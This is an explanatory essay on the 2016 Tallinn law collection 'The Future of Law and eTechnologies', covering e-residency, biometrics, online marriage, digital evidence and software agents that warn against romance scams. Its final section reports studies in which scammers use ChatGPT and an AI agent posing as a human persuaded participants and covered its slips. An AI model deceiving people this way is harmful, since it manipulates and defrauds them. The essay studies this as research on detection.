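# "The Future of Law and eTechnologies" (2016), edited by Tanel Kerikmäe and Addi Rull

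## The book and its editors' view of law and technology

*The Future of Law and eTechnologies* (2016) is a collection of ten chapters on how law should respond to digital technology. Tanel Kerikmäe and Addi Rull edited it at Tallinn Law School, part of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, and most of the contributors were lawyers or computer scientists in Tallinn. "eTechnologies" is the editors' word for digital technologies that raise legal questions. Topics include identity cards, online fraud, 3D printing, bitcoin, marriage registration and digital evidence. Springer published the e-book in February 2016 and the 233-page hardback in March. It advertised the book with its main thesis, that new technologies "are not meant to change common values but to accommodate them".

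Kerikmäe directed the law school at the time and Rull lectured there. Kerikmäe co-wrote the chapter on e-residency, the Estonian scheme that gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity. Rull co-wrote chapters on software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, and on smart contracts, which use software to carry out their terms.

The book follows an earlier volume from the same school, Kerikmäe (2014), *Regulating eTechnologies in the European Union*. That volume, written largely by doctoral students and young scholars, covered the many strategies and action plans that the EU had issued since 1999 to bring Europe online. Kerikmäe called them a "wall of text" and complained that little of it was law. In a chapter with Pawan Kumar Dutt, he recommended that the EU regulate through a few clear principles, including user-centricity, the ideal that digital regulation should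 start from the technology's users. Another contributor, Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, warned against writing a separate body of law for electronic government, because two parallel systems create more risk than benefit.

Estonia gave the book's contributors an unusual amount of material. The country regained its independence in 1991 and has let citizens vote online since 2005. Its government's chief information officer had a "no-legacy" rule that no vital public information system could be more than thirteen years old.

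### The case for a regional collection

In the foreword to the 2016 book, Burkhard Schafer, professor of computational legal theory at the University of Edinburgh, questions why the collection is organised by region when the internet causes much the same legal problems in Estonia as in India or the United States. He answers with an analogy from computer security. When almost everyone runs Windows, a virus that attacks Windows has devastating effects, and when everyone thinks "like Silicon Valley", any flaw in that model does damage everywhere at once. Following the comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand, Schafer treats national legal cultures as test beds for new rules. If a single model replaces them, lawmakers have fewer solutions to draw on when it fails.

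Schafer's best illustration is online fraud. Scammers send one story to thousands of people around the world, and a reader who knows how people in a given place speak and behave will often notice that the story is wrong.

The analogy works less well for legislation. A mixed population of computers slows a virus down because the virus cannot pass from one operating system to another. Variety between legal systems means that anyone who deals with several countries has to comply with the rules of each, a drawback Schafer does not discuss. Kerikmäe raised a similar concern in 2014, naming the uneven digital development of EU states as the main obstacle to a digital Europe. Outside rules can also limit local experiments. Schafer praises e-residency as a solution unique to Estonia, but notes that it may not comply with EU data protection law.

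### Why an invention cannot found a principle

Kerikmäe and Rull's own chapter, "Theorising on Digital Legal (Outer)Space", starts from the problem that technology develops faster than legislators can follow. In the editors' view, this ends the strict separation of law from policy that the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen defended, and it leaves open who supplies the principles for cases that legislators did not foresee.

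The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin described law as the command of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. The editors reason that if innovators now lead and everyone else follows, then innovators are the new Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. Some people defend this arrangement as a fair trade. The editors cite Christian Rudder's view that free services such as Google and Facebook compensate users for lost privacy, though Rudder admits that a fair balance is hard to find. They contrast this with the view of Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart that the coercive force of law should come from a legislator and never from an interest group. The Leviathan comparison is loose, because technology companies, unlike Austin's sovereign, must obey others and can lose in court.

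The editors' argument depends mostly on the claim that a legitimate rule must be identifiable in a "content-independent way". The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and the editors take the phrase from Martin (2014), *Judging positivism*. Roughly, Raz held that a rule can have authority only if people can recognise it as law without first deciding whether it is a good rule. For example, a driver can learn from a road sign that the limit is 50 kilometres an hour without judging whether 50 is wise. The editors conclude that a legal principle cannot be rooted in a particular invention, so wholly new principles for eTechnologies are unjustified. They see technology as a tool for applying values that people already share.

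This does not follow, because Raz's condition concerns how people recognise a rule and does not limit the rule's subject or the reason for making it. A statute about drones is as easy to identify by its source as a statute about contracts. If anything, the condition fits poorly with the editors' thesis, since it keeps moral argument out of identifying law, whereas they want shared values to come first. Martin's book is also an odd authority for the point, because it is a critique of Raz and repeatedly argues that his version of legal positivism "collapses from within".

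The chapter contains a better argument for the same conclusion. The editors observe that the founders of the first democratic states and constitutions broke the law as it stood (*de lege lata*), and that their new order became justified only once the people agreed to it and obeyed it. On this account, legitimacy comes from consent, which an invention cannot provide. That is a good reason to deny inventors the final say, but it gives little reason to think that values don't change, because those revolutions changed what people expected of a government.

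Courts have applied old rules to new things. In *Regulating the new*, Leenes (2026) criticises the reflex of demanding new regulation for every new technology and first asks whether existing law can cover it. Elsewhere, Leenes describes how the Dutch Supreme Court held that electricity counted as property under a provision written for tangible goods. The court reasoned that the provision was meant to protect an owner's assets, and that it covered electricity because electricity has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. The editors' thesis is at its most convincing in this case, where the court's approach worked because nobody seriously disputed the purpose of the old rule.

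Kerikmäe and Rull call technology a tool, but a few pages later they endorse the "synthetic theory" of Arthur Cockfield and Jason Pridmore, which they consider the most comprehensive in the field. Cockfield and Pridmore criticise scholars for treating technology as a neutral tool and ignoring its social effects. They want lawyers to revisit traditional approaches from time to time, since technology changes both the world and the outlook of the people who apply the law. The editors' two positions are probably compatible if a value can stay constant while the protection it needs changes. For example, paper files in a town hall are tedious to search, which helps protect privacy. Moving them to a database removes that protection, even though people care about privacy as much as before.

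### The citizen, the customer and the state

The editors' fears about technology become clearer in their discussion of digital identity. They draw on Miriam Lips, a scholar of digital government, who distinguishes three ways a system can recognise a person: by what the person is (fingerprints, DNA), does (clicking behaviour) or knows (passwords). In a "surveillance state", officials use such data to monitor people and sort them into groups, while in a "service state" they use it to meet a person's needs as a whole. Lips ends with a "fair state" perspective, which keeps the focus on the client and adds attention to citizens' rights. As a test, the editors ask whether engineers should develop electronic trackers to reduce police brutality or to discover citizens' attempts at crime. The device could be the same in both cases, which supports their view that purpose matters more than hardware.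 They do not say what a fair state would do if citizens wanted both uses.

They also consider a remedy from Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the founder of "social physics", which uses large data sets to predict how people behave. Pentland warned that governments might use such data while denying the public any chance to examine their conclusions, and proposed a "new deal on data" with three rights:

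- to possess data about oneself;
- to control how others use it;
- to dispose of it or distribute it.

The editors agree with a critic of Pentland who wrote that social physics practised alone means "dehumanization", and they object that Pentland gives rights to individuals without considering the community. This objection has some merit, because a person who distributes data about family or neighbours exposes them too, and an individual right of disposal does not protect them. But the editors propose no communal right in its place, and they dismiss the technicalities and cost of enforcing Pentland's three rights, which a legislator would have to address first.

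Kerikmäe and Rull contrast Europe with the United States on who should write the rules. The American lawyer Thomas Smedinghoff favoured a "federated" approach to online identity, in which private agreements set most of the rules, because he thought that jurisdictions differ and conflict and that public law in the area is too unclear to play more than a supporting role. Kerikmäe and Rull see an advantage for the EU here. Its legal system is young and grew out of international law and its members' constitutions, so it can regulate technology for citizens as well as for a market. Their evidence about American policy is thin, consisting of Smedinghoff's article and a news item about cybersecurity rules for government contractors. Their preference for public law does fit the rest of their argument, though, because if innovators are a new Leviathan, contracts they draft themselves will hardly restrain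 them.

The chapter closes with the comparison in its title. The editors recall that early space law consisted of fragmented and abstract acts on matters of unknown scope, and that states have still not agreed where outer space begins. They use this history inconsistently. In the abstract, they cite the emergence of space law as a time when lawmakers gave priority to common values, but in the conclusion they describe it as a situation they are "trying to avoid".

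Other lawyers have compared space law and digital law more carefully. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, several scholars would apply the general principles of space law to cyberspace by analogy, because they consider both a common good whose protection requires cooperation. *Outer Space and Cyberspace* (Meyer, 2016) draws parallels between the two as a guide to norms for conduct between states. Meyer's task is narrower than the editors'. Early space law addressed a few governments, while most of their book concerns private people, who buy, sign and marry online through systems that companies often own. The editors do quote a 1997 remark that space law was "no longer the sole prerogative of States", and infer from it that digital law should be user-centric and follow common values.

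### What neutrality tells a legislator

Under the principle of technological neutrality, a legal rule should apply whatever technology people use. This seems natural if values stay the same across technologies. The editors describe the principle as an "idealistic justification" and combine it with a second idea, that the law should intervene only when someone abuses their rights. The two ideas are separable, because a legislature could apply the same strict rules to every payment system and still be neutral.

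Kerikmäe was even more doubtful earlier. In the introduction to the 2014 volume, he called neutral regulation a "mission impossible at least for a while" because EU states differed so much in their digital development. Yet in the next chapter, he and Dutt recommended "technology-free regulation", meaning rules that rest on legal principles and avoid detailed references to technology.

By then legal scholars had been criticizing the principle for years. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) showed that its supporters used the term in several different senses. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) had already identified the main drawback, which is that abstract wording lasts longer but leaves people less certain of what the law requires of them now. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains why this is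 a practical problem for small firms. A company can simply install a component that a standard requires, but if the standard prescribes only a result, the company may have to guess which equipment will achieve it. Some regulators therefore add examples of equipment that complies. Koops suggests something similar on a larger scale, with abstract rules at one level, concrete rules at another, and periodic evaluation of both.

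Copyright law shows how much depends on the sense one chooses. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, finds three readings of the principle in Canadian judgments:

| Reading | What a court asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Do the words of the statute cover the new activity? | Digital copies that a broadcaster makes in the course of a licensed broadcast are still copies, so the owner's right applies |
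| Intermediate | Does the law have an equivalent effect on old and new technologies? | In judging whether free song previews are fair, a court does not count the total number streamed, since that would penalise digital services |
| Expansive | Which outcome serves the purposes of copyright? | Craig's own preference |

A judge who adopts the first reading may find infringement where a judge who adopts the third does not, and each can claim to be neutral. Craig calls the restrictive kind of equality "technology blindness" and argues that rights need to be continually recalibrated as technologies and values shift. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to the American scholar Brad Greenberg, accepts much of his criticism of neutral copyright law but attributes some of the errors to judges who failed to apply the neutrality principle faithfully.

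Kerikmäe and Rull would presumably choose the expansive reading, since they want law to serve values, but they would then disagree with Craig about whether those values change. They would also have to specify which values count, and their chapter answers this only in part. They put the rule of law and human rights first, but they also reproduce a list of the aims behind EU legal principles that includes privacy, equality and free competition, and they do not say which should prevail in a conflict. Rudder's trade of privacy for free services is such a conflict. Neutrality is somewhat useful to legislators who face it, because it reminds them to check whether a rule names a device when it could name a harm, but it does not help them decide how much privacy to protect.

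*Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (Almada, 2024) treats technology-neutral regulation as a delegation of power, in which the legislature leaves the wording open and someone else determines what the law requires of a given technology. The useful questions are then who holds that power and what legal limits bind them. The editors make a similar point when they compare the search for an objective lawmaker with *ius cogens*, the norms of international law that no state may set aside. They cite the international lawyer Anthony D'Amato's complaint that governments interpret such norms as they please. Officials and companies could abuse a vague appeal to common values in digital law in the same way.

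User-centricity is the editors' closest thing to a safeguard, but it is ambiguous because they name both the "eCitizen" and the "eCustomer" as the crucial stakeholders. These are often the same person, who can give up privacy for a service by accepting a company's terms and also vote for a law that forbids the exchange. A regulator who starts from the user still has to decide which choice to respect.

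## Digital identity and state services in Estonia

Three chapters of the book cover online services that the Estonian state provides or could provide, and a fourth covers collecting digital evidence in several kinds of legal dispute. In "E-Residency: A Cyberdream Embodied in a Digital Identity Card?", the most critical of the three, Sandra Särav and Tanel Kerikmäe find the technology sound but the law around it careless. Estonia began issuing e-residency cards in December 2014. The card lets a foreigner set up and run an Estonian company, sign documents and file tax returns from abroad. It gives no right to live or vote in Estonia, and an Estonian bank can still refuse the holder an account.

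### How the card works

Estonia had issued identity cards with chips since 2002, so it could offer foreigners a system that already worked. The system is a public key infrastructure, which proves identity with pairs of mathematically linked numbers called keys. Each pair has a public key and a private key, which is stored in a protected part of the card's chip. To sign a document, the holder puts the card in a reader and types a PIN, and the chip uses the private key to compute a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody should be able to work out the private key from it. A certificate, an electronic statement linking a public key to a named person, shows whose signature it is. The card carries two certificates, one for logging in and one for signing, and the state vouches for both.

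Särav and Kerikmäe explain that a thief needs both the card and its codes. Three wrong entries block the PIN, and a stolen card is useless once the state has cancelled its certificates. The attacks they could foresee would involve malicious software on the user's computer and would not compromise the identity system itself.

In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw in Estonia's ID cards. The cards used RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two very large secret prime numbers. RSA is safe only as long as nobody can find those primes. To save time, software on chips from the German manufacturer Infineon chose primes with a recognisable pattern, which made finding them expensive but feasible. An attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone, without the card or its PIN. About 750,000 Estonian cards had the flaw,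 including those of e-residents. That November, the government suspended the affected cards' certificates, and holders had to update their cards to a different kind of cryptography. Officials knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

Särav and Kerikmäe described the principle of public keys correctly, and the fault lay in one supplier's code. But they treated the state's backing as an assurance that the system would work, although the state depended on a foreign manufacturer for the keys it certified. The cards will soon need another change. Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026) reports that the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards, is preparing chips that can withstand attacks by quantum computers. The board says cards already in use remain secure until they expire.

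### Who gets a card, and who loses it

Under the original rules, an applicant gave the Police and Border Guard Board personal and biometric data and a written explanation of how they meant to use the card. At first, applicants had to travel to Estonia twice, once to apply and once to collect the card. From April 2015 they could use Estonian embassies and consulates, and from May they could apply online and make a single visit. The board checked the applicant's identity and reliability, and could search other databases without telling the applicant. The board, the Internal Security Service and the tax authority supervised cardholders, and the board could suspend or revoke a card.

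The law required applicants to have either a relationship with the Estonian state or a "legitimate interest" in using its online services, but Särav and Kerikmäe object that it defined neither. A relationship could mean anything from a past visit to a citizenship the applicant had given up. The law also said that e-residency should advance Estonia's economy, science, education or culture. A police officer could perhaps tell whether a new company would help the economy, but had no obvious way to decide whether someone who had visited Estonia twice would promote its culture. Särav and Kerikmäe suspect that the economic aim was the only serious one. The programme's managing director has since more or less confirmed this, describing the aim as more companies, more economic activity and more tax revenue, according to e-Residency's *Estonian e-residents generated a record €125 million of state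 revenue in 2025*.

Their second objection concerns the cardholder's legal position. The scheme's official concept paper called the card a benefit, not a right, and compared applicants to people seeking a visa. It argued that because nobody has a right to the card, the state cannot violate such a right by refusing or revoking the card, and need not give reasons. Särav and Kerikmäe reply that someone with an Estonian identity number and a state-backed signature has a closer relationship with Estonia than a temporary visitor does. They add that the drafters must have misunderstood fundamental rights.

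The comparison with visas is weaker than the chapter suggests. Since 2011, EU law has required states to give reasons when they refuse a short-stay visa and to allow an appeal. Revocation is also more serious than refusal, because a person who uses the card to manage a company may suddenly be unable to sign documents for it. Even if a state treats admission to a scheme as a favour, it can still owe an explanation to people who rely on it.

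Later policy made one criterion clearer. A bill's explanatory memorandum, published by Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, cites a strategy for 2022–2025 under which Estonia would generally not offer e-residency to citizens of states that pose a high risk to security or of misuse. It would prefer applicants from countries that cooperate with it on justice, security or law enforcement. Applicants can predict how this rule will apply more easily than they can with "legitimate interest", but it can exclude them because of their citizenship. They must still submit a motivation statement and pay a fee of €100 to €120, according to e-Estonia's *Factsheet e-Residency* (2026).

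### Ten million e-Estonians

The proposal that led to e-residency won a competition under the title "10 million e-Estonians by 2025". Särav and Kerikmäe calculated that issuing ten million cards between December 2014 and the end of 2024 would require about 2,715 a day, or 113 an hour if the Police and Border Guard Board worked around the clock every day of the year. In the first month and a half Estonia issued 463 cards, or about ten a day, and the board was already warning applicants of delays.

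They were right about the slogan, since e-Residency had gained just over 144,000 e-residents in total by September 2026, less than 1.5 percent of ten million. Fewer people than that can use the scheme, because only about 63,000 cards were valid at the end of 2025. The programme gained 13,828 e-residents that year, about 38 a day.

But the government's Digital Agenda, which Särav and Kerikmäe also cite, had a target of only 5,000 cards by 2020, and the scheme has done very well against that target. E-residents have founded more than 44,000 Estonian companies. By the programme's figures, the state received nearly €125 million from e-residents and their companies in 2025 and spent €10 million on the scheme. Estonian World's *Estonia’s e-Residency posts record revenues* cautions that much of the gain is concentrated and partly due to timing. Even so, Särav and Kerikmäe's doubts about capacity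 applied mainly to the larger target, which was more useful for publicity than for planning.

### Fingerprints for a card that is not a travel document

The chapter's most important legal argument is about biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images. A 2004 EU regulation requires them in passports, where they help border officials match a traveller to a document. The e-residency card has no photograph and is not valid for travel. But Estonia's Identity Documents Act called both nationals' and e-residents' cards "digital identity cards", so the biometric requirement covered both. The state kept the data in a central database for 50 years.

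Särav and Kerikmäe argue that this breached Article 6 of Directive 95/46/EC, the EU's data protection law at the time. The article allowed organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes, and only as much as those purposes required. They also cite the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, which had advised against central storage of biometric data where a system could verify people without such storage. In their view, Estonia had added e-residents to an existing law without considering whether a less intrusive method would work.

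The state answered that biometrics prevent one person from obtaining two identities. Särav and Kerikmäe mention this only briefly. They first call the biometric requirement plainly disproportionate, then concede that one can only speculate about whether the state's purpose justifies it.

The state's answer explains why it keeps a central database. A fingerprint stored only on the card can show that the person holding it is its owner, but to find out whether the same person applied two years ago under another name, an official has to compare each new applicant with everyone on file. A passport check could miss someone who has a forged passport or two genuine ones. However, preventing duplicates does not obviously require keeping the data for 50 years when the cards now last five, and it gives no reason to use the data for anything else. The objection is therefore stronger against the length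 of storage and possible later uses than against collecting the data.

Case law partly supported the two authors. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fingerprints in passports, but noted that the 2004 regulation provided for storing them only in the passport and gave no legal basis for a central database. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, makes biometric data used to identify people a special category that needs a specific justification, so the same complaint would have a firmer legal basis today.

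Estonia has meanwhile been making biometric data easier to collect. The current Identity Documents Act allows the state to hire contractors to collect and process applicants' biometric data. The state also plans to replace the plastic card with a phone-based identity. According to Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025*, applicants will submit facial images and fingerprints by smartphone, probably from 2027. A police official told the e-Residency programme that the police board would test the method on e-residency applicants first and might later extend it to other identity documents. Citizens may therefore have to use a procedure first tested on foreigners, whereas the complaint in 2016 was that Estonia had applied its citizens' rules to foreigners without much thought.

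The change also shows how ambiguous user-centricity is. The programme's managing director calls the physical card the biggest obstacle to growth and expects card-free e-residency to raise company formation by at least 20 percent. An entrepreneur who wants to avoid a trip to an embassy will probably welcome this, but may not want their fingerprints in a government database for decades.

### From e-residency to e-citizenship

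In the preceding chapter, Lehte Roots and Costica Dumbrava treat e-residency as a pilot project for European e-citizenship. EU citizenship gives people rights, such as free movement, but in their view little sense of a shared identity. They propose an e-citizenship card that people could use to vote in European Parliament elections, sign contracts and access other member states' online services. Long-term residents from outside the EU might receive one too. Roots and Dumbrava hope the card would increase participation and reduce the EU's democratic deficit.

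Roots and Dumbrava argue that technology weakens the link between living in a country and being connected to it, because people can now take part in a country's affairs from elsewhere. In the *Nottebohm* case of 1955, the International Court of Justice described nationality as a legal bond based on a "genuine connection" with a country, and lawyers have usually treated residence as the best evidence of one. Roots and Dumbrava compare e-residency favourably with Malta's decision to grant citizenship to investors, since e-residency attracts foreign money to Estonia without giving anyone a right to move to the EU. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that Malta's scheme broke EU law, which strengthens their comparison.

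The same contrast shows the main weakness in their proposal. They acknowledge that e-residency raises no important concerns about citizenship as long as it is a "mere bundle of services". E-residency is politically easy because it leaves out membership, which an e-citizenship would have to add. They also list electronic voting among the benefits of e-residency, but only citizens can use it, as Särav and Kerikmäe state. Since EU citizens can already vote in European elections, a card might make voting more convenient without making anyone feel more European.

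The scheme's founders had more modest ambitions. One of them, Ruth Annus, recalled in an account by e-Residency that an early working title was "Digital identity document for non-residents", which is more accurate. Dumbrava's *Welcome to E-stonia! E-residence and Citizenship in an Electronic Republic* also describes the policy's rationale as economic. Other governments have since launched similar programmes, according to *Conceptions of platform-based state-individual relationship* (2022), so Estonia did become a model for individual states.

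A 2024 revision of the EU's electronic identity regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone application that holds people's identity data and other credentials, and public services across the EU must accept it. Burt (2026), in *Germany approves digital ID law with biometrics opt-out for EUDI Wallet*, reports that Germany approved the legal basis for its version in October. The wallet offers much of the practical convenience that Roots and Dumbrava wanted, but each state provides its own, and using one gives nobody political rights. Särav and Kerikmäe had concluded that e-residency was a closed national system and no basis for a global identity, and the EU has indeed chosen to connect national systems instead of extending Estonia's.

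### Marriage and divorce online

Kristi Joamets asks why Estonians can sign contracts and vote online but cannot marry online. To answer, she divides the procedure into steps. A couple applies together in person, and an official explains the three property regimes they must choose from. After waiting at least a month, they return, and they are married once each says "yes" before an official. Divorce by agreement is simpler. The spouses file a joint application with a registrar or notary, and the divorce takes effect when the official enters it in the Population Register, the state's central record of personal data. One spouse can be absent if they have a good reason and provide certified consent.

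Most of these steps could be done digitally. The register already holds the couple's names, ages and marital status, a pop-up window could explain the property regimes, and two digital signatures could replace the spoken consent. Foreign documents are the main difficulty. An official has to judge whether a certificate is authentic and whether its contents satisfy Estonian law, and a scanned image is poor evidence of authenticity. Joamets therefore proposes a fully digital procedure for people whose data are all in the register and a partly digital one for everyone else.

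Joamets also questions the law itself, arguing that the waiting period may be an outdated custom because the state should not check whether adults are emotionally ready to marry. The editors want technology to fit existing values, whereas she uses it as a reason to ask which old rules are still worth keeping.

Joamets's treatment of consent is less convincing. She notes concerns about fraud and the protection of the weaker party, but deals mainly with forged documents and stolen cards. A digital signature shows that someone used the right card and code, but not whether anyone was pressuring them. A registrar can miss such pressure too, but at least has both people in the room. The concern also applies to divorce, where she sees no legal obstacle, since one spouse could press the other to agree.

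Estonia has moved partway toward her scheme. The Irish Times' *‘Will you e-marry me?’* (2026) lists applying for a marriage certificate among the things Estonians can do from a laptop, and since late 2024 couples have also been able to apply for divorce online. Applying is the easy part, because an official can still check the couple's papers and consent before anything becomes final.

### Digital evidence across borders

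The book's last chapter covers what happens when online dealings end in court. Agnes Kasper and Eneli Laurits examine "digital forensic readiness", an organisation's ability to make the most of digital evidence at the lowest cost. They draw on their own professional experience and a review of the literature on collecting digital evidence, which started from 296 articles.

Digital data are easy to alter, sometimes by the act of collecting them. Police used to switch off a suspect's computer and take it away, but switching it off can destroy whatever is in working memory, including traces of the passwords that would open an encrypted disk. If investigators instead examine the computer while it is running, they change some of its data. British police guidelines allow this if the investigator is competent, can explain each action and keeps a record that lets someone else repeat the process. Kasper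 and Laurits add that standards should vary with the case. A civil court may accept a printed email, while a criminal trial may require an exact copy of the whole disk.

They also report the English barrister Stephen Mason's warning that courts tend to presume a computer system is reliable, and that a defendant can hardly prove otherwise when its source code is a trade secret. The British Post Office scandal later showed the harm this can do. Courts had convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from accounting software that turned out to be faulty, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

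Kasper and Laurits summarise the legal requirements in a four-part model: the quality of the evidence, its accessibility, its availability across borders, and the discretion of whoever manages the case. The model is a reasonable checklist, but they do not test it on an actual organisation or dispute. Their suggestion that companies register with Safe Harbor, which covered sending personal data to the United States, was out of date when the book appeared, because the Court of Justice had struck down the arrangement in October 2015. They also overstate the 1995 directive by writing that it prohibited disclosure outside the EU without the person's consent. The directive made an exception for legal claims.

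The account of cross-border cooperation is better. Existing treaties mostly connected one state's authorities with another's and left the work to be done under local procedure. According to a 2013 survey, states issued nearly 20,000 requests under the Hague Evidence Convention, which covers civil and commercial cases, and only seven expressly asked for information in digital form.

The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable since August 2026, created a more direct route for criminal cases. Authorities in one member state can order a service provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in emergencies. For more sensitive kinds of data, they must usually notify the provider's host state, which can refuse on limited grounds. The regulation removes much of the delay that Kasper and Laurits described, and it gives private companies a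 larger role in criminal investigations. National courts still decide whether the evidence is admissible.

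## Software that prevents fraud and copying

Two chapters of Kerikmäe and Rull's book discuss software that would prevent fraud and copying. Better rules on evidence help only after the harm is done, and only if a court can reach the person who did it. In *My Agent Will Not Let Me Talk to the General*, Alexander Norta, Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, Anis Ben Othman and Addi Rull propose programs that warn people about internet scams. Paula-Mai Sepp, Anton Vedeshin and Pawan Dutt propose a way to print a 3D design without giving anyone a copy of it.

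### The general on LinkedIn

The chapter on scams starts from a real attempted romance scam, in which a swindler pretends to be in love to get money. In November 2014, a man calling himself a US general contacted a law professor on LinkedIn. The professor was evidently one of the authors, since the account is occasionally in the first person. She knew about such scams and kept writing to him out of curiosity.

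Within two days the general declared undying love. He said his daughter, not yet 18, was studying medicine at Oxford. He sent love letters that the professor traced in seconds to a website for people who want help writing them. When she made plans to meet, he pulled back. Then he asked for money for a special NATO flight home so he could be with his daughter for a kidney transplant. He sent a link to a Wikipedia article to introduce the superior officer who was to receive the money. When she asked for better evidence, he told her to forget the request.

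Norta and colleagues find few grounds for prosecution in this case. The man used a real person's photographs but invented the rest of his identity, and lying about oneself is rarely an offence. Data protection law mostly restrains organisations that hold information about people, whereas the target of a scam hands over her information herself. Fraud is a crime in most countries once the victim has paid, but the police have to find the offender, who is often abroad and outside their jurisdiction.

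The paper somewhat understates the reach of the criminal law. In England, for example, a person commits fraud by dishonestly telling a lie to gain money, whether or not anyone pays. But an English court could do little about a swindler it cannot identify or bring to trial, so the paper's point about enforcement stands.

### An agent as guardian

The paper explains why such scams flourish with routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. The theory looks at the circumstances of a crime more than at the criminal's character. A crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. The internet gives offenders many more ways to meet targets where nobody is watching, so the paper calls for software to act as the guardian.

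Their software agent has four parts:

- sensors, which collect events such as a new message;
- a knowledge base, which stores facts about the people and their conversation;
- a controller, which applies rules or machine learning to the events and the stored facts;
- actuators, which carry out the result, for example by displaying a warning.

The agent repeats this cycle until it reaches its goal. It follows event-condition-action rules, which tell the program to take a certain action when an event occurs and a condition holds. Suppose a user proposes a meeting and her correspondent declines. A listening agent recognises the refusal and stores it. Soon afterwards, the correspondent asks for money to cover the journey. The request is the event, the stored refusal is the condition, and the action is to flag him as suspicious and warn her. In the paper's version, a second agent first weighs the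 benefits of the contact against the risk.

This is a sensible rule, because the combination is more suspicious than a refusal or a request alone. It would probably have caught the general. It would also flag an honest soldier who could not get leave and was short of money, but that is tolerable if the agent only warns. The paper also suggests that programmers could enforce ordinary laws by writing them into the controller as similar rules. That is much harder, because offences often depend on intent, and a sensor can record a request for money but not whether the person means to repay it.

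Where the agent runs matters as much as its rules. The general deleted his LinkedIn profile after two or three days and asked for money over Skype, so an agent on LinkedIn would have missed the request. The paper proposes a platform outside the individual websites, with one main agent per user that coordinates several others. These could monitor keystrokes and activity on the user's desktop. They would then be able to follow a conversation from one service to another, but they would also collect a great deal of private information.

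### Nineteen patterns from one case

The paper turns the professor's suspicions into 19 "patterns", a format that software engineers use to describe recurring problems. The first 16 correspond to warning signs in her story. The other three are a request to leave the original site, an internet address that does not match the claimed location, and poor grammar from a supposed native speaker. Two of the 19 are narrower versions of others. All 19 concern the period after two people have started talking, and the paper leaves the other stages of online dating to future work.

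One case is a weak basis for a general detector, and this one was unusual because the target was an expert. The scammer later admitted to her that he had realised she was not a suitable choice. A list drawn from a clumsy, failed scam will contain many mistakes that a better swindler avoids.

The patterns also contain errors that would matter to a programmer. In the story, the professor's fourteenth warning sign is that scammers sometimes send gifts or flowers to make a victim less suspicious. But Pattern 14 is called "Lack of gift" and describes a scammer who fails to send one. An agent built from this pattern would warn the user when flowers didn't arrive, rather than when they did, as in the story. Each pattern also ends with a "resulting context", which is sometimes a warning to the user and sometimes a scam that continues undetected.

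Norta and colleagues report no test of whether the patterns detect scams. They built an ontology, a formal vocabulary of agents, risks, offences and other concepts, and used a program to check whether its definitions contradicted one another. Even if the definitions are consistent, an agent using them might not be able to tell a scammer from an honest but awkward suitor.

### Scams written by language models

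The authors foresaw that programs might pose as human daters. Now that this has happened, several of their warning signs are less useful. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of human trafficking. The researchers later added questions about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. A victim is now less likely to notice bad grammar, a borrowed love letter or a sudden change of style. Schafer also hoped that local knowledge would expose a story written for thousands of people, but this is less likely when software can adapt the story to each of them.

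Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent built on models from 2024 and early 2025. The participants believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. The study's design may explain part of the gap, because the human partners had only six hours of training and recommended a different app. Still, the AI kept up the deception well. When it forgot a participant's name, it avoided being found out by apologizing for being forgetful.

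The same researchers generated 250 romance-scam dialogues and ran three commercial moderation tools on them, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. In a comparison set, one tool caught almost all the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands. A romance scam consists mostly of friendly messages, and the tools checked each message separately. The 2016 design has an advantage because its knowledge base would let the agent connect a request for money with something said a week earlier.

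But using that history is difficult. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned victims' reports into 11,573 structured scam conversations and tested whether models could tell when the scammer was about to ask for payment or otherwise complete the scam. A small language model trained on the task scored 83.4 out of 100 on the main ranking measure. A simple method that used only the number of exchanges so far scored 77.6, and four larger general-purpose models without special training scored between 63 and 70. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that recognising suspicious phrases is easier than following a scam's progress.

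*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor to the 2016 proposal, a chatbot for the messaging service Line. The chatbot is designed to identify which of seven stages a scam has reached, explain its reasoning and give advice. In a test, it chose the right stage for 100 of 152 passages from accounts of scams on Reddit. For the first request for money, it was right in only 8 of 28 cases. It assigned the other 20 to the next stage, in which the scammer keeps asking, so a user would still have received a warning.

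Neither test included honest conversations, so neither shows how often such a system would wrongly flag an innocent person. That rate is probably the most important number for a guardian that watches everyone. If one conversation in a thousand is a scam, an agent that catches every scam but wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would give about ten false warnings for each correct one, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

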